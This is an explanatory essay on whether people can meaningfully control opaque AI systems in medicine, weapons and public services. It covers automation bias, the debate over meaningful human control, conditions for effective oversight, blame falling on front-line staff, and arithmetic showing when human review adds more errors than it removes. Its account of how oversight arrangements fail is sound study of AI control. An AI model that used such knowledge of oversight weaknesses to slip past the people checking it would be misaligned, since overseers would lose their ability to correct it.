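# Can People Meaningfully Control Opaque AI in Critical Domains? The Evidence and the Proposed Oversight Designs

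## The question and the terms it uses

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Governments, hospitals and armed forces rely on it to make risky uses of AI acceptable. However, many current systems turn inputs into outputs in ways that nobody can follow in detail, including the engineers who built them. Computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and physicians disagree about whether someone overseeing such a system meaningfully controls it.

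A radiologist at a breast-screening clinic is reading a mammogram that a neural network has already assigned a category on BI-RADS, the scale radiologists use to grade how suspicious a finding looks. She has a minute or two to accept the category or replace it. She is the *reviewer*, the person who checks an AI system's output and may accept, change or reject it. Replacing the network's category with her own is an *override*, and it is a *false override* if the network was right. Medicine is a *critical domain*, a field of use in which a wrong output can cause serious or irreversible harm to health, safety or rights. The network is an *opaque system*, or black box, because she can see the image and the resulting category but cannot follow how the network got from one to the other.

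Suppose the network is wrong and she half suspects it. She can agree with one click, but to object she has to find reasons. According to idw, a German science news service, participants in a workshop on human oversight debated how to avoid this imbalance of effort. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and it affects experts too. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience. This is good evidence that suggestions sway radiologists, but it doesn't show whether they do better or worse with the system over a whole day's images, most of which the system may read correctly. The paper also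 cites aviation research in which time pressure made the bias worse.

The clinic could arrange her work differently. It could add *explainable AI*, methods meant to show people why a system gave a particular output, such as a map of the image regions that most affected its score. It could use *escalation*, in which the network handles routine images and passes her only the cases that a rule or a low confidence score picks out. It could also set a *reliability target*, the share of final outcomes that she and the network together must get right, and adopt any arrangement that meets it. Herbert Simon called this kind of choice *satisficing*, which means taking an option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one.

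### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a very long calculation. A mammogram, for example, enters as a grid of brightness values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer, until the last layer produces a score for each category. Engineers design the layers, but a training program sets the weights. It compares the network's answers on labelled examples with the correct ones, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many small batches of images. The resulting weights number in the millions or billions, and individual weights need not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise, such as a cyst or a calcification. An engineer can print all the weights and redo every multiplication for one image, and still have no reason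 for the scores that a doctor could check.

Even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what led to a specific output, as *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) notes, so secrecy is not the root of the problem. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it, but it has too many weights and connections to inspect or its developers retrain it before anyone finishes inspecting it. It is opaque in principle when no human, user or developer, is in a position to understand it. They hold that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are both, because training produces part of the program and nobody can tell afterwards which parts came from the designers and which from statistical patterns in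 the data. The causes they give for opacity in principle include mathematics that nobody has worked out yet, so it is not necessarily permanent.

Two other obstacles are also often called opacity. In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity, which *Data over dialogue* (2025) applies to medicine. The company that sold the clinic its network may conceal the training data or the design. The radiologist may lack the technical education to understand a description of the model. The third kind is what Burrell calls a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the scale at which people reason. A disclosure rule can address concealment and a course can address missing education, but neither removes the mismatch. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) builds on Burrell's point that different forms of opacity call for different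 remedies.

There is reason to be suspicious when a vendor or public agency blames mismatch for its model's opacity. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that an organisation chooses its algorithm and therefore how opaque it is, that opaque models often outperform explainable ones only slightly, and that useful disclosures are often possible even for models nobody can explain. An organisation that would rather not answer for its decisions gains from claiming that opacity is unavoidable and leaves it nothing useful to disclose. The paper cites research on machine learning for public policy, which does not settle whether a simpler model could read mammograms nearly as well. Even so, a clinic that invokes opacity should first have to show that it needed the opaque model.

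### In, on and off the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data and acts on it. The radiologist is *in the loop* if no report goes out until she approves it. She is *on the loop* if the network files reports by itself while she watches and can interrupt it. She is *off the loop* if she plays no part while the system runs, although people may have tested it beforehand and may audit it later.

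Wood and Rebera illustrate why the difference matters. A security service uses an opaque system to flag threats in video, and the system flags an unarmed man. A guard checks the footage, sees no weapon and does nothing. He can overrule the system without knowing why it erred because he can see for himself that the man is unarmed, and he has the time and authority to act on what he sees. If the same system is built into a weapon that selects and engages targets, the same error may kill the man, perhaps beyond the range at which any operator could call the weapon back.

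Being in the loop does not guarantee that any of those needs are met. In Wood and Rebera's example, no trader is fast enough to intervene in high-frequency trading. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes controllers who remain technically in the loop, or legally liable, after losing the ability to steer the system. AI agents, which receive a goal and choose their own steps towards it, make those needs harder to meet. Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act quickly and across many systems at once, so a small mistake can cascade through a workflow.

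For this reason, definitions of *human oversight* require more than a person's presence. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, define it as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system runs, to reduce risk sufficiently. They build on Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), whose *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also sets out conditions that the overseer must meet. The EDPS counts oversight as meaningful only if it improves the decisions, which excludes a signature added as a formality. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, uses the term more narrowly, for human judgment when an algorithm delivers a particular prediction. His criticism is limited to oversight in this sense, and he favours other ways for people to govern algorithms.

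### Where "meaningful human control" comes from

The phrase arose in the debate on autonomous weapons, and Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) is an early statement of it. Article 36, a British weapons-policy NGO, was responding to a contradiction in its government's position. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as a small technical step, and as legal if the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war.

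Article 36 replied that a bare promise of human control was too weak, because someone always sets a few parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It called for meaningful control over individual attacks, with at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and the reason the system suggested a particular object. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. An opaque system has most trouble supplying the reason for its suggestion. Article 36 was writing about weapons, but the radiologist has the same problem when her screen shows a category without a reason.

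People soon began to shorten the phrase. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that they were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so they might mean control over a weapon, its critical functions or each strike. Governments have not settled the matter since. According to *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, while a group of governmental experts at the United Nations is still asking for clarification of what type and degree of human involvement is necessary.

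Meanwhile, other fields took up the idea. Zgonnikov and Siebert, in *Meaningful human control*, list automated driving and medical decision support among them. Green gives an example from public services, quoting a Washington State law that lets agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Not everyone who discusses such control endorses it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review, counted 59 passages that endorsed it as a guiding principle, 6 that criticised it and 103 that took no position. One criticism was that doctors may have to give up such control in some emergencies.

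These uses of the term share a dissatisfaction with token involvement and a concern for responsibility. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) likewise treats control and accountability as the two parts of the idea. Control is meaningful, then, when it makes a real difference to what the system does and a person can fairly be held accountable for what the system does. A radiologist who clicks "accept" two hundred times a day may meet neither condition, even though her name is on every report.

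### Three answers to the question

In *Is human oversight to AI systems still possible?*, an editorial in *New Biotechnology*, Holzinger, Zatloukal and Müller (2025) ask whether people can still oversee AI in high-stakes fields, particularly biotechnology. They conclude that complete oversight may no longer be viable in certain contexts, but that strategic interventions, built on collaboration between people and AI and on principles of trustworthy design, can preserve accountability and safety. They discuss explainable AI, people in the loop and regulation as ways to do this, and acknowledge that each has limits. Holzinger had long pressed for more human intervention in AI, according to *Human-centred artificial intelligence*, a scilog profile published by the Austrian Science Fund, so his doubts about complete oversight do not come from hostility to the idea. The claim that strategic interventions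 can preserve accountability and safety is an editorial judgment that needs separate evidence.

Langer and colleagues hold that people can control AI systems if organisations design for it. Their report, which came out of a week-long seminar in summer 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, is more a programme of work than a finding that oversight already succeeds. They say effective oversight depends on the overseer's access to information and power to intervene, and also on interfaces, workload, training and clear roles. They don't expect anyone to get this right at the first attempt, and propose that organisations measure, for example, how a system performs with and without its overseers, then revise the arrangement.

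Green thinks that such control is often illusory, so governments should restrict their use of algorithms. He surveyed 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight of public-sector algorithms and compared them with research on how people handle algorithmic advice. He found that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them. He also argues that the policies make flawed tools look safe and shift the blame for their errors onto front-line staff. He would still let agencies use an algorithm if they first justified it, showed evidence that the proposed oversight works, and won public approval. Maoz (2026), in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, reaches a similar conclusion about military AI, but argues from the premise that people do not understand the systems' inner workings.

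Green and the Dagstuhl group both want tests of whether oversight works, but they disagree about what should happen while those tests are missing. Green would keep the algorithm out of use, whereas the Dagstuhl group focuses on improving oversight step by step.

A third camp doubts that a person must oversee each output. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) interprets meaningful human control as direct oversight of a system's actions by an operator who can intervene. It proposes replacing this concept in military thinking with meaningful human command, partly to ease the tension between the benefits of autonomy and the reluctance to give up control. Wood and Rebera take a similar view, arguing that people of sound judgment who know a minimum about what a system does can use it responsibly without fully understanding it. Davidovic (2023) lends this view some support in *On the purpose of meaningful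 human control of AI*, which argues that people want control for at least five purposes and that different purposes call for different institutions. For example, a well-tested network with occasional checks might be enough for a clinic that wants only safety, but it might not be if the clinic also wants someone to be accountable to the patient.

Some proposals fall between the camps. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), for example, proposes that people accept an AI system's recommendations by default where it has proved reliable, and keep a human arbiter for conflicts and for cases outside the system's competence. The radiologist would need to do much less in routine cases, but someone would still have to notice when a case isn't routine.

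### What the evidence can settle

Philosophers can work out by argument what control consists of and whether opacity rules it out, but they cannot determine by argument alone how many wrong readings a tired reviewer misses. Researchers can calculate how many errors reach patients from the network's error rate, the number of images and the share of errors a reviewer catches. They can also use this calculation to identify workloads that make the promised control impossible, but the results depend on the accuracy of the rates used.

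Experimenters can measure those rates. They can isolate what makes a difference by giving only some reviewers an explanation, a warning or more time, but the tasks are usually shorter and tidier than real work. Field researchers observe real work, including its quotas and managers, but have more trouble separating causes. A case report proves that a particular failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does, partly because the news seldom covers errors that reviewers catch.

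In biotechnology, a laboratory can sometimes check an AI system's proposal with a physical experiment before anyone relies on it. People may then control the outcome without understanding how the system reached its proposal, but this applies only to fields where such a check exists and arrives in time. Lawyers can establish who has a duty to oversee a system and who is responsible when it fails, under rules such as the European Union's AI Act. Experiments and field studies are needed to show whether the person with that duty can carry it out.

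## What control requires, and whether opacity rules it out

To test whether people control an opaque system, researchers first need to know what counts as control. One ward of an imaginary hospital has an alarm for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Every hour, a neural network uses each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results and notes to calculate a risk score, and it pages the nurse on duty if the score passes a threshold. She examines the patient, then calls a doctor or dismisses the alarm. Neither the hospital's staff nor the company that sold the network can follow how it arrives at its scores.

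### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts an idea from the philosophy of free will. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action when they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong reason to act differently would, in enough circumstances, change what the person does. The process must also be the person's own. An agoraphobic man who can't bring himself to leave the house when someone in the street needs help recognises the reason to go out but can't act on it. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else planted. A woman who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she chose that method.

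Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process by which people act, and they adapt both requirements to it. *Tracking* requires that the system respond "demonstrably and verifiably" to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. Besides getting the right result, the system must be one that would have behaved differently if the relevant facts or reasons had been different. They illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to sort new pictures of wolves and huskies correctly by relying on snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. They accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold, short of perfection, for how reliably a system must respond.

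*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like that of a drunk driver, who was too drunk to control the car when it crashed but could have decided earlier not to drink. If a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that commanders will answer for its use, and the commanders accept that duty but overrate the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

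On this account, a person can control a system without approving each output, and the reasons the system tracks need not be the operator's. An automated car, for example, should follow the traffic rules that public authorities set, even if its driver disagrees with them. Control also does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, which makes the commander culpable.

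These conditions are too abstract to build from, so in *Meaningful human control* Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties that engineers could design for. They worked with examples from automated driving and hiring, but the properties also fit the sepsis alarm:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which covers where it ought to work as well as where it can. The hospital might allow the alarm on adult wards but forbid managers to use its scores to ration intensive-care beds.
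- The people and the system have compatible pictures of the situation. If the nurse takes silence to mean that a patient is safe, when the network is actually missing his blood results, their pictures conflict.
- Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A nurse who may dismiss alarms but has no time to examine anyone has authority without the ability to use it well.
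- Explicit links connect what the system does to human decisions. Whoever sets the alarm's threshold knows at the time that she will answer for it, and after a missed case an investigator can find out who set it.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that these explicit links may go beyond what tracing originally required. They still want the links because without a record, nobody can check whether a system meets the condition.

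### What the person on duty needs

A hospital could satisfy much of this through its managers and suppliers and still leave the nurse helpless. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues consider what the person overseeing a system needs. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

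She has *causal power* if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her no such power, and neither does an objection that her employer ignores by default. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options, and distinguish them from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line. She has *epistemic access* if she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it. She has *self-control* if she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone who hits a stop button by reflex still has self-control, but severe lack of sleep can take it away, as can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. She has *fitting intentions* if she wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

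Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk. These conditions match those in most philosophical accounts of responsibility, which require a causal connection to the outcome, sufficient knowledge and some autonomy. Common excuses show why the conditions are plausible. After a death on the ward, a nurse might say that she could not have prevented it, that she had no way of knowing, or that she was having a seizure at the time. It is unfair to blame her if any of these is true, but otherwise she is at least partly responsible for the failure.

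A nurse who ignores an alarm out of spite is fully responsible for what happens, but her intentions make her a poor overseer. Sterz and colleagues therefore define effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They warn against reading their definition of responsibility as a legal one, since the law varies by field and country. They also allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, so the nurse's responsibility does not excuse the hospital.

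If this equation is right, a hospital that wants to hold the nurse responsible for missed cases must first give her most of what she needs to do the job well, including training and time.

### Which conditions opacity threatens

Opacity does not affect the nurse's causal power. She can examine a patient, call a doctor or dismiss a page whether or not she understands the score, and any limits come from staffing and rank. Her self-control depends more on how long she has been awake and how many pages she has received since midnight. Opacity has little effect on her intentions, with one possible exception. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report after an override may let a wrong output stand if they don't expect to have a good explanation. An opaque alarm makes that explanation harder to write, because the nurse can't identify the step the network got wrong.

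The nurse's epistemic access suffers most. She can find out a good deal at the bedside about whether a patient is likely to have sepsis, but she also needs to know how much weight an alarm deserves. Suppose that in the hospital's old records nearly every patient with sepsis had a blood culture, a test that doctors order when they suspect an infection in the blood. A network trained on those records might learn to raise the score whenever a doctor orders a culture. It would do well on the old records, and most of the alarms the nurse saw would look correct. But it would be of little use on the ward, because it would page her about patients whom a doctor already suspected of having an infection and not about the others.

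Such an alarm would also fail at tracking, as the classifier that looked for snow did. It would respond to the doctor's suspicion, when the hospital wants it to respond to the disease. Opacity doesn't cause this fault, since a simple scoring formula that gave points for a culture order would have it too. But anyone could find the fault by reading the formula, whereas testers have to examine the network from outside, for instance by deleting the culture orders from test records and seeing whether the scores drop sharply. They can do this without following the calculation, but they can only test the possibilities that occur to them. Opacity therefore mainly threatens the requirement that tracking be demonstrable and verifiable.

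Opacity is less of a problem for tracing than it seems, because tracing requires someone who understands the alarm's capabilities and effects, but that person need not understand its weights. A senior doctor could meet this condition if she had studied the alarm's misses and false alarms on the hospital's own patients and knew she would be held responsible for them. She would struggle only if the errors followed no pattern she could find.

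### The argument that opacity defeats control

Many people, Maoz among them, think that opacity does more damage than this. Spelled out, an argument of this kind runs as follows:

1. Nobody meaningfully controls an AI system without knowing enough about it to tell when to intervene and to answer for the result.
2. To know enough, a person must be able to follow how the system gets from its inputs to its outputs.
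3. Nobody who uses or supervises an opaque system can follow this.
4. Therefore, nobody who uses or supervises an opaque system meaningfully controls it.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and premise 3 is true by definition. Premise 1 is hard to deny, since tracing and epistemic access both require knowledge. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether premise 2 is true.

Sterz and colleagues in effect reject the argument that opacity rules out control, because they require sufficient knowledge, not perfect knowledge. An overseer may be unsure or even ignorant of parts of her situation as long as she knows enough to achieve her purpose. The security guard who could see that the flagged man was unarmed knew enough. The nurse has similar evidence when the alarm goes off for a patient who is sitting up with a normal temperature and blood pressure. But this reply works only where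 the overseer has a check that doesn't depend on the network. If the alarm is meant to predict sepsis half a day before the first symptoms, the nurse may find nothing at the bedside whether the alarm is right or wrong. And when the network misses a patient, she gets no alarm to check.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, Alex London (2019), a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues against requiring a diagnostic system to justify its recommendations from a model of causes and the principles of the field. Doctors often can't do this themselves. For nearly a century they prescribed aspirin for pain because it worked, without knowing how. London also thinks that people overestimate how well experienced doctors can explain their own judgments. If medicine needs accuracy and reliability more than explanations, it would be a mistake to give up an accurate system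 for a less accurate one that people can understand.

The aspirin case is a good counterexample to premise 2. A doctor who knew the right dose, the likely effects and which patients should avoid the drug had control over its use in any ordinary sense, and she had the kind of knowledge that tracing requires. But the same may not be true of the sepsis alarm. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital and every year, whereas a supplier can retrain a network, and a hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping can change. Evidence that the alarm worked elsewhere two years ago may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works on this ward now. The alarm also does part of the diagnosis, whereas a doctor prescribing aspirin does all of it herself. London's point supports relying on opaque systems that people have tested properly for the task at hand, not on opaque systems in general.

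Both replies are compatible with a weaker version of premise 2. In that version, to know enough, a person needs either a way to check outputs without relying on the system or good evidence of when the system errs. If that is right, opacity rules out control only where both are missing, as with a long-range sepsis forecast that nobody has tested on the hospital's own patients. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

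### Control without anyone watching

Evidence of when a system errs is mostly useful before anyone switches it on, when people decide where to use it and with what settings. Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks such decisions can be enough for control even over weapons. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that armed forces can permissibly use some weapons that select and attack targets with humans off the loop.

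Wood calls Article 36's demand for human control over individual attacks a ban in disguise, and points out that it would also forbid anti-missile defences to which few people object. He also thinks that tracking, which requires a system to respond to moral reasons, is too strict a condition for control. If he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, he controls the temperature, even though the thermostat can't take into account that a sick colleague is about to visit and needs a warmer room. If the colleague suffers, Wood has been thoughtless, but he hasn't lost control of the thermostat. He adds that international law places its demands on the people who use weapons and doesn't require the weapons themselves to respond to moral reasons.

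Before launching a weapon, those people can restrict what it will do. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or send it out only at night, when farmers are in bed. They can limit its range and program it to switch itself off after an hour. They can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, and give it a list of markings that identify things it must not strike. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

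Wood then distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems that people let decide for them. A soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square, and sends a suitable weapon, has made the decision himself. An analyst who approves a list of targets recommended by an AI system may have decided very little, even though no strike goes ahead without her approval. Wood therefore thinks that a person in the loop can have less control than a person off it. He doesn't claim that all decision-support systems have this effect, since much depends on design and training.

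Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes one way control in the loop can become a pretence. Developers test a targeting system together with its operators. If the operators keep distrusting correct identifications whenever the target is near something that only looks like a school bus, the developers may remove the misleading detail from the screen, which improves the operators' accuracy. But by the time the system passes its tests, its developers have adjusted the display until operators tend to accept the machine's recommendations, so it is unclear how much the operators' approval adds. Davidovic also sees no clear moral difference between picking one target and defining a class of targets within a box on a map, if the information is equally good. She would keep a person in the loop wherever that works better in practice.

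The sepsis alarm has a policy loop too. The hospital chooses the wards, sets the threshold and decides which patients to exclude, and these choices may matter more to patients than how the nurse responds to any single alert. If Wood is right, anyone asking who controls the alarm should consider the committee that made those choices as well as the nurse.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with part of this. They accept that people can control a system from a distance in space and time, and they suggest giving automated cars separate lanes so that the cars never encounter pedestrians they can't handle. This is similar to keeping an anti-tank weapon away from farms. It also suggests that the thermostat is a weaker objection to tracking than Wood believes, because tracking applies to the whole arrangement of people, machine and surroundings, so the machine itself does not have to recognise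 every reason.

Their real disagreement is about whether commanders can be relied on to make the judgments that control requires. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to judge its accuracy, the chance that civilians are nearby, whether it can comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needs, whether her staff could switch it off, whether the enemy could tamper with it, and how well trained its operators are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that requiring these judgments ensures that commanders can make them reliably. They also cite concerns that people who depend on computers for their decisions feel less responsible for the consequences. Wood agrees that control requires competence. But he assumes that users are competent, that they act in good faith, and that the weapon does not go on learning in the field, which is a lot to assume in a policy for every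 army.

Wood's own later work raises a second objection. The anti-tank weapon's users could plan around bulldozers because they knew the weapon confused them with tanks. Wood and Rebera concede that with an opaque system it may be impossible to set suitable limits, because users may not know what mistakes could occur, or why. Limits on place, time and range would still contain the damage, but users could not tailor them to an undiscovered weakness.

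Wood answers that unpredictability doesn't remove control. A soldier who throws a grenade controls it without knowing where each fragment will land, and if a weapon is too unpredictable to confine to lawful targets, using it is unlawful for that reason. This preserves his claim about control by setting a much lower standard for it. He accepts that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of his gun and is using it criminally. Most people who ask for meaningful human control want it to prevent that kind of use as well. Wood's argument does show that control can exist without anyone watching, but it is most convincing for systems whose weaknesses their users know, and users are least likely to know the weaknesses of opaque systems.

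### When to use an opaque system at all

Wood and Rebera say that, by default, a person should not use an opaque system, meaning one she can't fully understand. She should choose a deterministic system or do the work herself unless the opaque system clearly improves matters. They treat judgment as a limited resource that runs down with fatigue, stress and the number of decisions, and recovers with rest. A commander should therefore consider handing tasks to an opaque system when she expects she would otherwise run out of judgment before making all the decisions that need it.

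In Wood and Rebera's example, a commander is coping with an enemy build-up but expects to be overwhelmed if a second front opens. Her simpler systems can't take enough of the load, and her superiors and subordinates have no capacity to spare. She might let an opaque system sort surveillance data, or let it choose and attack targets by itself as long as those targets are only incoming missiles and drones. Someone who follows this rule should have almost no capacity for judgment left at the end of the day, and having plenty left means she delegated too much. Wood and Rebera think the rule also protects people's skills, because people keep doing the work themselves whenever they can. They admit that they have no sure remedy if people always hand over the same task first.

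It is hard for a tired person to notice that her judgment is failing, because noticing takes judgment. Wood and Rebera reply that superiors should know their subordinates' limits and take the decision away from anyone unfit to make it. But in their example the superiors are as overstretched as the commander. Under the rule, the commander would also switch on the least predictable system when she will soon have little attention left to watch it, so the limits she sets beforehand matter even more. Wood and Rebera also hold that good judgment can't be reduced to rules, so an outsider would have trouble checking whether she had used it. Their advice not to use opaque systems by default is easier to apply, and a hospital could adopt it immediately.

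### Blame without control

The accounts above concern when it is fair to hold someone responsible, but organisations may assign responsibility in other ways. After a patient dies of sepsis that the alarm missed, an inquiry will find from the shift record that the nurse on duty was allowed to call a doctor and didn't. The inquiry may have much more trouble identifying the person who chose the threshold, or the engineer whose training data led the network to wait for a culture order. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases where the person closest to a machine takes the blame for its failure although she had little control over it. Her blame protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

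The nurse had causal power, since she could have examined the patient at any time, but she lacked epistemic access, because nothing told her that this patient was the one to examine. An inquiry that considers only her authority will miss this. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that people should not serve as ethical or legal scapegoats, and their rule that responsibility must not exceed authority or ability is meant to protect people in her position. Commanders could be in the same position if the law held them responsible for weapons they had no realistic chance of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that courts may find it difficult to enforce responsibility without real control, so holding people responsible in this way can fail the victims too.

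Philosophers can say that an inquiry should ask what the nurse knew and could have done, but not whether nurses on real wards usually know enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately left "sufficient" vague in their definitions because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different amounts of knowledge and power, and did not try to settle how much is enough in any given setting. Their conditions describe someone who is in a position to reduce risk but do not measure how much risk she removes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise call for psychological and social research into whether drivers are able and motivated to take over from an automated car when prompted. It would take experiments to find out how often the nurse catches a wrong score, but arithmetic can partly show whether she has time to examine every patient the alarm flags.

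## How much a reviewer can catch: the arithmetic of oversight

Suppose a hospital uses an opaque AI system to draft each patient's list of take-home medicines. A pharmacist reviews every list and can change anything on it. She will miss errors in some lists and introduce errors into some that were right. Whether her review makes patients safer depends on how often she does each and how often the system is wrong.

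### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists describe tasks like hers with signal detection theory. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to oversight, where the signal to detect is an error in the system's output. Each list arouses some suspicion in the pharmacist. Wrong lists arouse more on average, but an unusual dose can be correct and a dangerous one can look routine, so some correct lists seem more suspicious than some wrong ones. She overrides a list when her suspicion passes a threshold. Overriding a wrong list is a hit, and accepting one is a miss. A false override, in which she overrides a correct list, is called a false alarm.

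Her *sensitivity* is how well her suspicion separates wrong lists from correct ones, and it is independent of her threshold. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows how a single accuracy figure mixes the two. Two people take a memory test in which they have seen half the faces before. One recognises 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16% of the new ones, so 84% of the answers are correct. The other recognises 98% of the old faces but wrongly claims to recognise half of the new ones, so only 74% are correct. Both are about equally good at telling old faces from new, but the second person scores lower because they say "old" on weaker evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the hit rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Both people have a d′ of about 2.

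If the hospital tells the pharmacist to be more suspicious, she may only lower her threshold, catching more errors but also spoiling more correct lists. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) calculates that staff who detect 21.5% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 50.6% at a 20% rate, with no gain in skill. Language models that check other systems' work can shift in the same way. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving such models a detailed trace of the procedure behind an answer cut their misses from 1.4% to zero but raised their false alarms from 39% to 60%. In a batch with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, that is 15 extra false alarms for every extra error caught.

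Higher sensitivity requires better evidence or more skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) says that signs of an error must be available to overseers, who must then notice and correctly interpret them. Although the system is opaque, the pharmacist can look for such signs by comparing the list with the patient's records.

### When review adds errors

Suppose the system drafts 10,000 lists and 2% of them are wrong. The pharmacist catches and corrects 60% of the wrong lists, and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct ones. Without her, 200 wrong lists would reach patients. She corrects 120 of them and misses 80. But she also introduces errors into 294 of the 9,800 correct lists, so patients receive 374 wrong lists, nearly twice as many as without her.

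She isn't a bad reviewer. Her d′ is about 2.1, slightly higher than that of the two people in the memory test. But there are 49 correct lists for every wrong one, so she spoils more lists than she corrects, even though she rarely overrides a correct one. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, the same pharmacist would reduce the number of wrong lists from 1,000 to 670. She would correct 600 of the 1,000 wrong lists, miss 400 and spoil 270 of the 9,000 correct ones.

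The break-even point between these cases is easy to derive. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong. For each output, review removes p × h errors on average and adds (1 − p) × f. These are equal when

p = f / (h + f).

With the pharmacist's rates, this is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. If the system errs less often than that, her review adds more errors than it removes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) uses the same accounting for methods that overrule a vote among several answers, and also counts overrides that replace one wrong answer with another. A pharmacist may likewise notice a wrong dose and replace it with a different wrong dose, so h should include only the errors she corrects.

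A reviewer who used to help can therefore start to do harm when the system improves, even if her own skill stays the same. Her skill may also decline, because skills fade without practice. Gan and Gan's figure of 21.5% comes from an illustration in which an automated checker is so good that the organisation stops paying for its staff to practise. When the checker first fails, they catch that share of errors, whereas staff who had worked with a less informative checker catch 75%. These results come from a model with assumed rates of skill loss, so they show that the effect is possible but not how large it is in hospitals.

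*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) deliberately assumes that human reviewers are always right, which makes the break-even rate zero. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) instead models a security analyst who correctly identifies 90% of real attacks. When the analyst has time to review every alert instead of about one in eight, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. Detection also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analyst dismisses some real attacks that the system had caught.

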